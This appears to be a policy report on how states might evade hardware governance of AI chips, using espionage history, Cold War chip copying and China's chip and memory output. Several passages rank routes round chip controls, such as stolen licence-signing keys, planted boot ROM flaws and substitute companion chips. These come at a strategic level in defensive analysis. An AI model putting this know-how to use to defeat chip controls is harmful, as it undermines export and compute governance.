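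The Crypto AG operation is the best sourced of those covered here. Miller relied on a secret CIA history and a German account, and US and German officials did not dispute that they were genuine. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) questioned 32 current and former officials and confirmed the foreign ownership and the weak machines in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It judged the CIA history authentic, though wrong in some details about Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) also described the joint ownership in its official reply.

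Because the CIA owned the manufacturer, it could design a class break into the machines. But the CIA and its partner could not keep the weakness to themselves. The Swiss committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned of the weak machines in 1993 and collected technical information so that it could break their encryption too. If the United States put a secret override into governed chips, other countries would have the same reason to look for it.

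China has no prospect of buying Nvidia, so it couldn't repeat the operation, but it could avoid governed chips. Miller writes that neither China nor the Soviet Union ever bought Crypto AG's machines, because both suspected the company's ties to the West. If the Chinese government distrusted governed chips, it could likewise tell its companies to use domestic ones, even if those were slower.

### Captured machines and stolen key lists

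In January 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. According to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, the ship carried four types of cipher device. One of them, the KG-14, had no use on board because the navy had already taken its keys and instructions ashore (U.S. Department of Defense's *Section V Cryptographic Damage Assessment*).

American officials regretted losing the technology but thought their messages were safe because the keys changed every day (DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*). They were right in principle, because engineers design a good cipher machine on the assumption that the enemy will capture one, and make its security depend entirely on the key (Crypto Museum).

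But the Soviet Union already had a source of keys. In late 1967, John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist, walked into its Washington embassy and offered to sell secrets. Station HYPO says he delivered keys for the KW-7 cipher machine in early January 1968, just before North Korea captured a KW-7 on the Pueblo. A 1992 NSA report, quoted by Unredacted (2013), concluded that with the ship's material the Soviets "had everything they needed" to read certain naval communications. Maneki says Walker's spy ring, which lasted until 1985, reportedly helped them decipher more than a million messages. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, has suggested that the Soviets wanted the ship captured for its KW-7, but this is one man's recollection. It also isn't certain how the machines reached Moscow.

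Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* quotes a later study by Laura Heath, an army major, of why one of the systems Walker had betrayed was defenceless against a single sailor. In her abstract, reproduced by Whitecaps (2005), Heath blames cursory background checks and far too many people having access to the keys. The navy's audits could not have detected copying even in theory, because a photographed key list is still in the safe when the auditor counts it.

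The owner of a governed chip is in the same position as the Soviet Union after the Pueblo's capture. The owner has the machine and can study it indefinitely, but the regulator or manufacturer holds the licence-signing key. That key should be easier to protect than the navy's keys, which had to be on every ship, because it can stay in one building with a few trusted staff. But the navy's keys expired daily, so the Soviets had to keep paying Walker for new ones. A chip might accept the same signing key for years, so one theft could be enough.

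### What an insider is worth

An insider can give a state several things, and they differ greatly in how much work remains on each chip.

| What the attacker obtains | What it makes possible | Work left on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Layout files | Finding the right circuits without mapping the chip | Opening the chip and editing it |
| Firmware source code | A faster search for flaws | Little, if the search finds a flaw common to all chips |
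| Key that decrypts the firmware | Reading the firmware, as with Apple's Group ID | Little, if the search finds a flaw common to all chips |
| List of the chips' private keys | False location reports | One calculation per report |
| Licence-signing key | Valid licences for any chip | One calculation per licence |
| Firmware-signing key | Firmware without the checks | One installation |

The licence-signing key would be more valuable to an attacker than a whole laboratory for breaking chips. In an earlier example, a laboratory that needed one day to break each chip would take about 270 bench-years to unlock 100,000. With the key, an ordinary computer could produce 100,000 licences in a few minutes. The chips would accept these licences as genuine, and nobody would have to open a package or risk ruining a GPU.

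Source code is less useful to a state, which could extract the firmware from the chip anyway, as Rohlf expects. Having the code would save time, but the state would still have to find a flaw. A recruited engineer could plant a flaw, so the state would not have to find one. A deliberate error in the boot ROM would look like an ordinary mistake and would be permanent.

The manufacturer could replace a stolen key once it knew about the theft, but the chips would accept the old key until an update revoked it. Expiring licences would not force the owner to install that update, because an owner who can forge licences doesn't need to renew them and can keep the chips offline with their old firmware.

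States have stolen signing keys. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft traced to China used one of the company's keys to forge login credentials and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and never established how the group got it. Such theft does not always require a state, as the teenagers of Lapsus$ had stolen Nvidia's signing certificates a year earlier. A well-guarded licence key would be harder to steal, but a state could keep trying for years.

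Recruiting people is riskier than breaking into computers. The Intercept pointed out that GCHQ could have bribed or blackmailed a Gemalto employee, or burgled a factory, but that each carried a substantial risk of exposure. But if a company keeps its keys on isolated networks, a state may have to recruit someone with access.

### Prosecutions over chip secrets

Recent criminal cases show that people inside the leading chip companies pass on secrets, though not necessarily to a government. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets about its 2-nanometre process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and prosecutors alleged that he wanted to help it win more of TSMC's business. The charges included offences under Taiwan's National Security Act, but the alleged motive was commercial and Tokyo Electron is from a friendly country.

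The South Korean case is harder to classify. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, with leaking memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer with local government investors. One former employee allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which computer monitoring would not have caught. Government money in CXMT gives the Chinese state an interest in the result, but it doesn't prove that an official ordered the theft. To prove that, prosecutors would need evidence such as instructions or payments from an intelligence officer.

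A Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML to three years in prison in July 2025 for sending chipmaking information to Russia in breach of sanctions. Because Russia was cut off from Western chip technology, the information was valuable to it whether or not a Russian agency had asked for it.

These cases involved manufacturing knowledge, not the keys or firmware that protect a chip. They are therefore better evidence of a state's chances of making ungoverned chips than of its chances of defeating the controls on governed ones. Who ordered a theft matters little for making chips, because a stolen process works equally well in the factory either way. It matters more for signing keys, because rival chipmakers have no use for them and the likely buyers would be governments and people holding locked chips.

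### Why the record may mislead

The Intercept quotes the cryptographer Adi Shamir as saying that "cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated," and most of these operations fit that description. GCHQ searched emails for keys, Walker sold keys, the CIA bought the manufacturer, and the Soviets read the embassy's documents before anyone encrypted them. Only the work presented at the Jamboree resembles the laboratory experiments on chips, and its one reported success was against a PC security chip.

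Part of this pattern may come from how such operations are discovered. A company can notice that someone has broken into its network, and an embassy can find a bug. But when a state buys 50 phones and takes them apart in its own laboratory, there is no victim to notice, so the public would hear of it only through a leak. Laboratory attacks are therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest. States probably do still prefer to steal keys, because it saves a lot of work.

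The known cases also come from a few unusual disclosures. The documents on Apple, Gemalto and the NSA's interceptions all came from Snowden, and proof that the CIA owned Crypto AG became public only after 50 years. All the operations from that period are American, British, German or Soviet, so they provide no direct evidence of how good Chinese laboratories are. Their targets were also much simpler than a modern AI accelerator.

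The documented attacks differ from an attack on AI chips mainly in what the state wanted. A spy can learn a great deal from one typewriter or one month's keys, but someone trying to train a large AI model needs thousands of working chips. At half an hour each, the Soviets could have fitted all 16 known typewriter implants in about eight hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person, which a state could easily staff. Editing a chip with an ion beam takes far longer and may destroy it. No public case shows a state doing such work on thousands of devices. When intelligence services did defeat devices in large numbers, they had the keys or controlled the manufacturer.

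## What past attempts by states to copy chips achieved

A state with a chip factory can try to manufacture a chip it is locked out of, which a hobbyist facing a locked console cannot do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists secretly making powerful chips without the mechanism that governs their use as one way to evade a system of governed chips. The best-documented attempts to reproduce foreign chips are those of the Soviet Union and East Germany, which had samples, spies and factories but rarely caught up.

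### Three routes open to a state with a factory

A state can copy a governed chip and leave out the control. It needs the circuit design, which it can steal or work out from samples, and a factory able to build the chip. A copy is attractive because it can run the original's software. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment later declassified, says that copying IBM's mainframes had saved the Soviets most of the cost of developing software.

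A state that designs its own chip does not have to find and remove a control, because its engineers never put one in. It does need experienced designers, and it has to write or adapt the software that makes the chip useful. It also needs a factory just as much as a state that copies a chip does.

The cheapest option is to keep the original processor and replace only the part that contains the control. That part is much simpler than the processor, so an old factory could probably make a substitute. This works only if the control is on a separate part and the processor can't detect the substitution. It also produces no new processors, so the state still has to buy or smuggle governed ones.

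### How a chip is copied

Copiers first strip a sample chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer. They trace the wires and transistors in the photographs to recover the circuit, then redraw it to suit their own factory, which may need wider wires or larger gaps between them. They use the new layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. Then they run test batches and adjust the process to raise the yield, the proportion of chips that work. A factory with a 5% yield has to make 16 times as many chips as one with an 80% yield to get the same number of working ones.

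Yakovlev's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor* describes these steps for Zilog's Z80, an American processor from 1976. An institute and a factory near Moscow began copying it in 1990, by which time it was popular in home computers. The team included specialists in reconstructing a circuit from a chip's layout. According to an employee of the institute, the team had a complete equivalent after nine months and four attempts.

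Zilog's designers hid six traps in the Z80 to thwart copiers. They used transistors that looked ordinary but were permanently on because of a manufacturing step that left no visible trace. A copier might see a logic gate with three inputs when only two had any effect. (Becker's team later proposed sabotaging chips by a similar method.) Masatoshi Shima, who designed the traps, heard from the Japanese company NEC that they had delayed one copier by about six months. The Soviet team found traps by probing a chip's circuits and then learned to recognise others. The maker of a governed chip could use the same trick to make a copy fail when someone removes the control, but Shima's account suggests this would delay a copier by only months.

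The Soviet team took much longer to produce the chip than to design it. For the earliest chips, the Angstrem factory put East German silicon into its own packages. That silicon was labelled U880, the name of East Germany's copy of the Z80. Angstrem began using its own masks only towards the end of 1993. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably caused some of the delay.

A sample chip or a stolen design shows where each transistor goes but not how to manufacture the chip. *Constructing Socialism*, Stokes's history of East German technology, recounts that the economist Joseph Berliner pointed this out in 1976. The layout doesn't include the temperatures, timings and purity of materials that a factory needs, and engineers find many of these by trial and error. The CIA noticed the effect in Soviet processors, which engineers often divided among several simple chips, even with technologies for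 which Western firms considered this inefficient. It concluded that Soviet factories had trouble making large single chips.

Even a complete foreign-built factory may not be enough for a state to produce a technology at scale. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed the Soviet Union a finished plant in Yerevan, with extensive documentation, for making plated-wire memory, an alternative to memory chips. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, since the Japanese equipment worked. The Japanese company stopped making this type of memory in the year it delivered the plant.

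A state that stole the design of a modern AI chip might be unable to copy it directly if its factories used an older process. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Its predecessor, the A100, which TSMC made with a 7 nm process, has 54 billion on 826 square millimetres. At the A100's density, the H100's circuits would cover about 1,220 square millimetres, but a standard lithography machine can print only about 858 in one exposure. A state with the H100's files but only a 7 nm factory would therefore have to split the chip or cut it down, which comes close to designing a new one. It could instead copy the A100, which dates from 2020.

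### Soviet copies of Intel and DEC designs

The Soviet bloc divided the work of copying chips by manufacturer. According to CPU Shack (2022), Soviet enterprises copied Intel's processors, East Germany copied Zilog's and Bulgaria copied Motorola's. The division can't have been strict, because the CIA also found a Soviet copy of a Motorola part.

The CIA compared the dates of nine Soviet chips with those of their American originals. The four that appeared between 1977 and 1979 were three to five years behind, with an average of four. The five that appeared between 1981 and 1983 were four to seven years behind, with an average of six. Nine chips are a small sample, but the trend fits the CIA's forecast that the American lead in microprocessors would grow.

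The copies themselves were good. The K580, a version of Intel's 8080A, was one of the most widely used processors in the Soviet Union. ZeptoBars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) reports that enthusiasts recovered the whole circuit of one version, which has 4,758 transistors. Its layout was similar but not identical to Intel's, and they found no differences in the instructions it could carry out. The layout fits the CIA's view that Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own factories.

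The larger Soviet failure was in quantity. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. On fragmentary evidence, the CIA suspected Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Small production runs also slowed improvement, because chipmakers learn which steps cause faults by making very large numbers of chips. The CIA nevertheless thought the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects, which needed few of them. A state that wants to train a leading AI model, by contrast, needs 100,000 chips or more.

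The Soviet Union also copied the PDP-11 minicomputers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer, with similar results. The copies came three to five years after the originals and ran DEC's software without changes. In 1979 Soviet officials were struggling with yield and reliability and hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982. By the end of 1981, after about a decade of production, almost 100,000 of DEC's PDP-11s were in use.

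According to the CIA, DEC introduced the first of its more powerful VAX computers in 1978. The CIA expected a Soviet equivalent by the end of 1985, but one such machine, the CM 1700, probably came about two years later. Computer History Wiki's *CM 1700*, a hobbyist page, gives a total of about 3,000 machines between 1987 and 1990 and compares their speed with that of one of the weakest VAX models. The first VAX's processor had filled 23 circuit boards, but at the end of 1987 DEC began shipping the CVAX, which put about 180,000 transistors on one chip. DEC sold $2 billion worth of CVAX-based systems within a year, according to Bitsavers' *CVAX (1987)*. A copier could build the older machines from simple chips but needed an advanced factory to make the CVAX.

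DEC's engineers expected some CVAX chips to reach the Soviet Union, so they engraved the slogan "When you care enough to steal the very best" in Russian on the silicon. An intelligence agency had told them that the slogan came from a stolen VAX at a Soviet missile site. According to the Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents*, the original Russian meant only "When you care, get the best". If the agency was right, the Soviet military had obtained a VAX, but the story is not evidence that anyone copied the CVAX.

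Imported machinery seems to have helped the Soviets more than copied designs did. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that they had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment over about ten years. It said this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The Pentagon wanted stricter export controls, so it had an interest in stressing imports, but the CIA's secret assessment also put the Western lead in microprocessors at 4–6 years.

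The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the gap to widen again, because copiers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more difficult manufacturing steps. AI can now help with the tracing, as the laboratory work on chip images suggests, but copiers still have to get the factory to work. The Soviet bloc copied chips on a large scale but kept smuggling them too. The same office estimated that traders illegally shipped as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

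### East Germany's copies and its one-megabit chip

East Germany was the most technically advanced of the Soviet allies, but in 1977 its leaders learned that it was up to nine years behind in microelectronics (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*). It spent heavily to catch up. According to Stokes, microelectronics research and development took about 20 billion East German marks between 1981 and 1988, with a real value of at most a quarter of a West German mark each.

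East Germany successfully copied Zilog's Z80. It had a working version in the early 1980s, only a few years after the original, and the factory in Erfurt kept making it after German reunification. Yakovlev adds that Zilog could have claimed infringement but later used the factory's successor as a distributor.

The East German VAX was a more limited success. At the end of 1985, after several failed plans for a computer of its own, the government ordered the Robotron company to make an exact copy of DEC's first VAX. Robotron's engineers wanted to copy a newer machine, because this one would be ten years old by the time they could produce it. The ministry insisted, mainly because East German factories could supply 75% of the components. Robotron's version appeared in May 1987, nine years after the original. Copying kept East Germany behind partly because the choice of machine depended on what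 its own factories could make.

In 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, tried to import a newer computer, the VAX 8800, probably as a model for another copy. Bulgaria stopped the truck carrying it, and a Bulgarian export company then offered East Germany what was probably the same computer for $2.15 million. Stokes argues that this reliance on the Stasi did lasting harm, because engineers who could expect a foreign sample had less reason to solve problems themselves. In 1971 the Stasi had assigned its own informants to develop a new chipmaking technique from an imported prototype, which deprived the factories' engineers of the experience.

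East Germany's most ambitious project was a one-megabit memory chip, which could store about 35 typed pages. It was part of a programme budgeted at 2.2 billion marks for research and 6.4 billion for factories and equipment between 1987 and 1990. East Germany already knew that yield was its weak point. In March 1981 the head of its main chip company had asked Toshiba to let East German specialists question its engineers about yields for a much simpler memory chip, and to sell him American lithography equipment. Toshiba agreed to most of his requests, but not immediately to the equipment. Pressure from the United States soon curtailed the cooperation.

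By early 1988 East German engineers had designed the one-megabit chip, but they lacked about half the equipment needed for pilot production. At the end of 1987 the country had not yet achieved stable production even of a chip with a sixteenth of that capacity. Engineers on a parallel project to make an advanced microprocessor had foreign samples to study, but lacked the testing equipment to turn what they learned into a manufacturing process.

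On 12 September 1988 the developers presented the one-megabit chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Toshiba had been mass-producing an equivalent for two years, so the gap seemed to have shrunk from nine years to two. But Marotz says each East German chip cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, and series production never began. The plan was to make about 100,000 chips a year from 1990 or 1991, as many as Toshiba made in a day, according to the German weekly Jungle World.

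Even the chips on display may not have been genuine. Staff replaced the original with a similar part shortly before the ceremony, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, and Stokes thinks the one Honecker later took to Moscow may not have been East German. The country's research centre did make working chips in small quantities, but a prototype is a poor measure of how far behind a chip industry is.

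| Original | Copy or equivalent | Years between them | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080A, 1973 | Soviet K580, 1978 | 5 | CIA |
| Intel 8086, 1977 | Soviet K1810, 1983 | 6 | CIA |
| DEC VAX-11/780, 1978 | East German K 1840, 1987 | 9 | CIA and Stokes |
| Zilog Z80, 1976 | Angstrem's version from its own masks, 1993 | 17 | Yakovlev |
| Toshiba's one-megabit memory, about 1986 | East German U61000, 1988 | 2, but only as a prototype | Marotz |

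Espionage made many East German factories more efficient, but it did not give the country a competitive chip industry. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, summarised an earlier version of the study, which found that espionage had raised productivity in electronics by 41%. But the same summary put West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's, even with the stolen information.

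### Licences and stolen know-how in China

Some Chinese processors resemble foreign ones because a foreign company licensed the design. In 2016 the American company AMD licensed a processor design to a Chinese joint venture, and the Chinese firm Hygon then sold server chips closely based on it. Hygon had AMD's help, so its chips are not evidence that China can reconstruct a foreign processor from samples.

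The better-documented disputes concern manufacturing. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had misappropriated trade secrets from TSMC, and SMIC settled for $200 million and a block of its shares. Even with those secrets, SMIC did not catch up with TSMC. The South Korean charges over Samsung's memory technology and CXMT also concern manufacturing steps. The Soviet Union and East Germany couldn't get this kind of know-how from a sample chip. A state that acquires it can also use it to make chips of its own design, so it has less reason to copy a governed chip.

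The Cold War cases are more useful for showing which step in copying a chip is hardest than for predicting how long it will take. China won't necessarily be as many years behind as the Soviet Union was. The CIA blamed the Soviet lag partly on central planning, production quotas, excessive secrecy and managers who had no reason to take risks, whereas China's chipmakers have commercial customers and can learn from large production runs. But an H100 has about ten million times as many transistors as a Z80, and very few suppliers make the machines needed to produce such chips.

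### Replacing only the part with the control

A separate control chip is much easier to replace than a whole processor is to copy. The original Nintendo Entertainment System checked cartridges with a separate lockout chip, and owners could disable the check by cutting one of the chip's pins. If an AI processor relied on a simple "allowed" signal from a companion chip, a state could make a substitute that always sent the signal. Even a factory decades behind TSMC could make such a simple chip.

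The designer can make substitution harder by giving each companion chip a secret key and having the processor require it to sign a fresh random number. A substitute without the key can't produce a valid signature. The attacker then has to extract the key from each companion chip or alter the processor so that it skips the check. The processor must verify the signature itself, so part of the control is no longer on the separate chip.

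China already has a workforce that can repair Nvidia's boards without Nvidia's help. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, described about a dozen specialised firms that fix H100s, A100s and other AI chips. One firm could repair up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200. The first also had a test room for 256 servers. The firms' work included finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support a "nonstarter", but these firms had enough business to expand.

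Chinese workshops have also moved the processors of Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards onto new circuit boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. This takes more skill than a repair because it requires a new board design and firmware that accepts the extra memory. Neither repairing nor modifying a board involves defeating a control designed to resist removal, so these cases show skill with boards but not the ability to break a governed chip.

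The repair prices give a rough idea of *m*, the cost per chip, for work on a board. One firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. If replacing a companion chip cost the same, treating 100,000 GPUs would cost $140 million to $280 million, well within the largest budget in RAND's levels. The two firms together would need about 12 years at their stated capacity, but a state could equip more workshops. The cost could be much higher if the designer used secret keys or an enclosure that destroyed them when opened.

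The separate processor in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal has advantages for a treaty, because several countries can inspect one design and use it with different accelerators. Aarne and Petrie note that manufacturers tend to integrate existing security functions closely with their own main processors, so it is hard for governments to get other companies to adopt those functions alone. This integration also makes the functions hard for an attacker to replace. A separate processor depends much more on the tamper-responsive enclosure around it.

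If the control is spread through the main die, as in Petrie's off-switch, a workshop has no separate part to replace. Skill with circuit boards would help little, and the state would again need either a laboratory that can defeat the chip or a factory that can produce enough alternatives.

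## How much computing power a state can build without governed chips

Petrie and Aarne admit that nothing technical stops a country with its own chip industry from designing accelerators without a control. The number and speed of the chips it can make limit its computing power.

Few countries could make their own advanced AI chips. The candidates include Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, which has Intel for processors and Micron for memory, and Japan, which is preparing to make advanced processors. Any agreement to make governed chips standard would probably include all four. Russia and Iran have no factories close to being able to make such chips. The remaining candidate is China, which already makes accelerators in large numbers.

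### China's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from a 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The study compares Nvidia with Huawei, whose Ascend chips provide about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce.

Epoch counts output in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip in 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. Epoch estimates how many chips Huawei can finish by adding up the memory available from each source. The last two columns below follow from Epoch's figures.

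| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
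| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. If Huawei makes 80% of China's total, the whole country would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

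That share is small, but 880,000 H100-equivalents is almost nine times O'Gara and colleagues' 2025 figure of 100,000 for training a leading model. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would alone provide slightly more computing power than that figure. A government that gave one laboratory absolute priority could therefore attempt a training run of that size using only ungoverned chips.

A state with enough ungoverned chips to train a large model might still fail, because a chip count ignores software and the links between chips. According to Epoch, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Still, a chip shortage is more reliable at limiting how widely a country can use AI than at preventing it from training one large model.

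### Process node and yield

The contract chipmaker SMIC makes most of Huawei's newer processors. Export controls keep ASML from selling China the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm instead of 13.5 nm. To print fine details, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and makes errors more likely. Epoch estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

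Errors do the most damage to large chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working dies is

*Y* = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula also suggests why Huawei changed its design. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 18% of dies that size would work. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, for which the yield would be about 35%.

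Poor yields make the chips expensive, but they don't determine how many Huawei can finish. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It also projected that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it could pair all the available processor dies with HBM. That would be roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

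Huawei has also obtained dies from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. Epoch says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company. A state can get ungoverned processors from a foreign factory by disguising the customer, without smuggling finished GPUs or breaking into them. A rule that every high-end chip must carry a mechanism would have to cover orders like these, and TSMC would have to recognise them.

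China is trying to replace the foreign immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses to make 7 nm chips. It began producing its own in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). It makes about five a year, while ASML makes 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). SMIC therefore still depends on machines it has already imported, so the MATCH Act's proposed limits on servicing them could matter.

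EUV is much further away. A Chinese EUV prototype exists, but as of August it had not made any chips, James reported. In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex unveiled a light source for such a machine. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese. The source's output is 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more.

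Langdao Silex promises a commercial version of its light source in three to five years, but experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China announced an earlier type of lithography machine years ago, but he had yet to hear of any factory using it for mass production. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Even if Langdao Silex meets its schedule, SMIC could not use EUV for large numbers of chips before about 2030.

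### High-bandwidth memory

A language model reads its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes a reply, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the delay because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the processor. Slow memory does less harm when the model reads a user's prompt, which requires more arithmetic per byte read from memory. Epoch thinks Huawei designed the 950PR chip for reading prompts because the company couldn't get enough HBM.

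China relied on foreign memory in 2024 and 2025. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Unlike a hobbyist, who gets no advance notice of a console's next security update, a state often learns of export controls before they take effect and can stockpile.

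CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is supposed to replace these imports. In June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel estimated in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of its HBM dies would work and that 70% of those would survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. In October, Reuters' sources gave a similar figure of 20% to 30% for a newer type called HBM3E, while the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix, gets around 70% (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT therefore has to process about three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

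No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of December. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM but had not named the supplier. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high, unless Huawei's supplier is Chinese.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Wang and colleagues say ordinary memory earns it higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. They expected CXMT to assign only about 30,000 of its 350,000 monthly wafers to HBM by the end of 2026, rising to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The Chinese government could order a faster switch, since state investors will hold well over 30% of the company even after it goes public. Wang and colleagues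 already allow for some government pressure, but a crisis could bring much more pressure. CXMT would still need stacking equipment, and a government order would not improve its yield.

Smuggling fills part of the gap. Wang and colleagues report that some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that export rules don't treat as finished processors, and that others in China remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips. According to Popa, HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. A governance mechanism in the processor would not prevent this trade, because the buyers want only the memory.

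### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, and that Huawei could not make one million without more foreign HBM. Epoch estimates 1.5 million for the same year.

The two estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. Epoch counts 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to the earlier forecast. It adds 510,000 that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues mentioned as an option but considered unsuitable for leading models. They also expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch thinks the stockpile lasted into 2026.

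The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. An error in those figures would affect both. The estimates also use different chips. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, while the version of the 950DT in Epoch's estimate needs four larger ones. Epoch calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative. It infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at two companies suspected of diverting Samsung's memory.

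Epoch's longer forecasts depend mainly on how much HBM Huawei can get.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

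If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate excludes chips with slower memory. Counting them would raise the 2026 share from about 0.5% to 2%. Epoch calls the scenario with smuggled HBM implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. A state could afford that, but would have more trouble finding willing sellers during a worldwide shortage.

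The 2030 figure is rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip used in the calculation. It also compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output, so Huawei's share in 2030 would be lower if Nvidia kept growing.

### Performance per chip

More memory alone would not close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which together give it an advantage of nearly 200 times. Epoch expects the memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028 but the advantage per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, which would still leave a gap of about 100 times.

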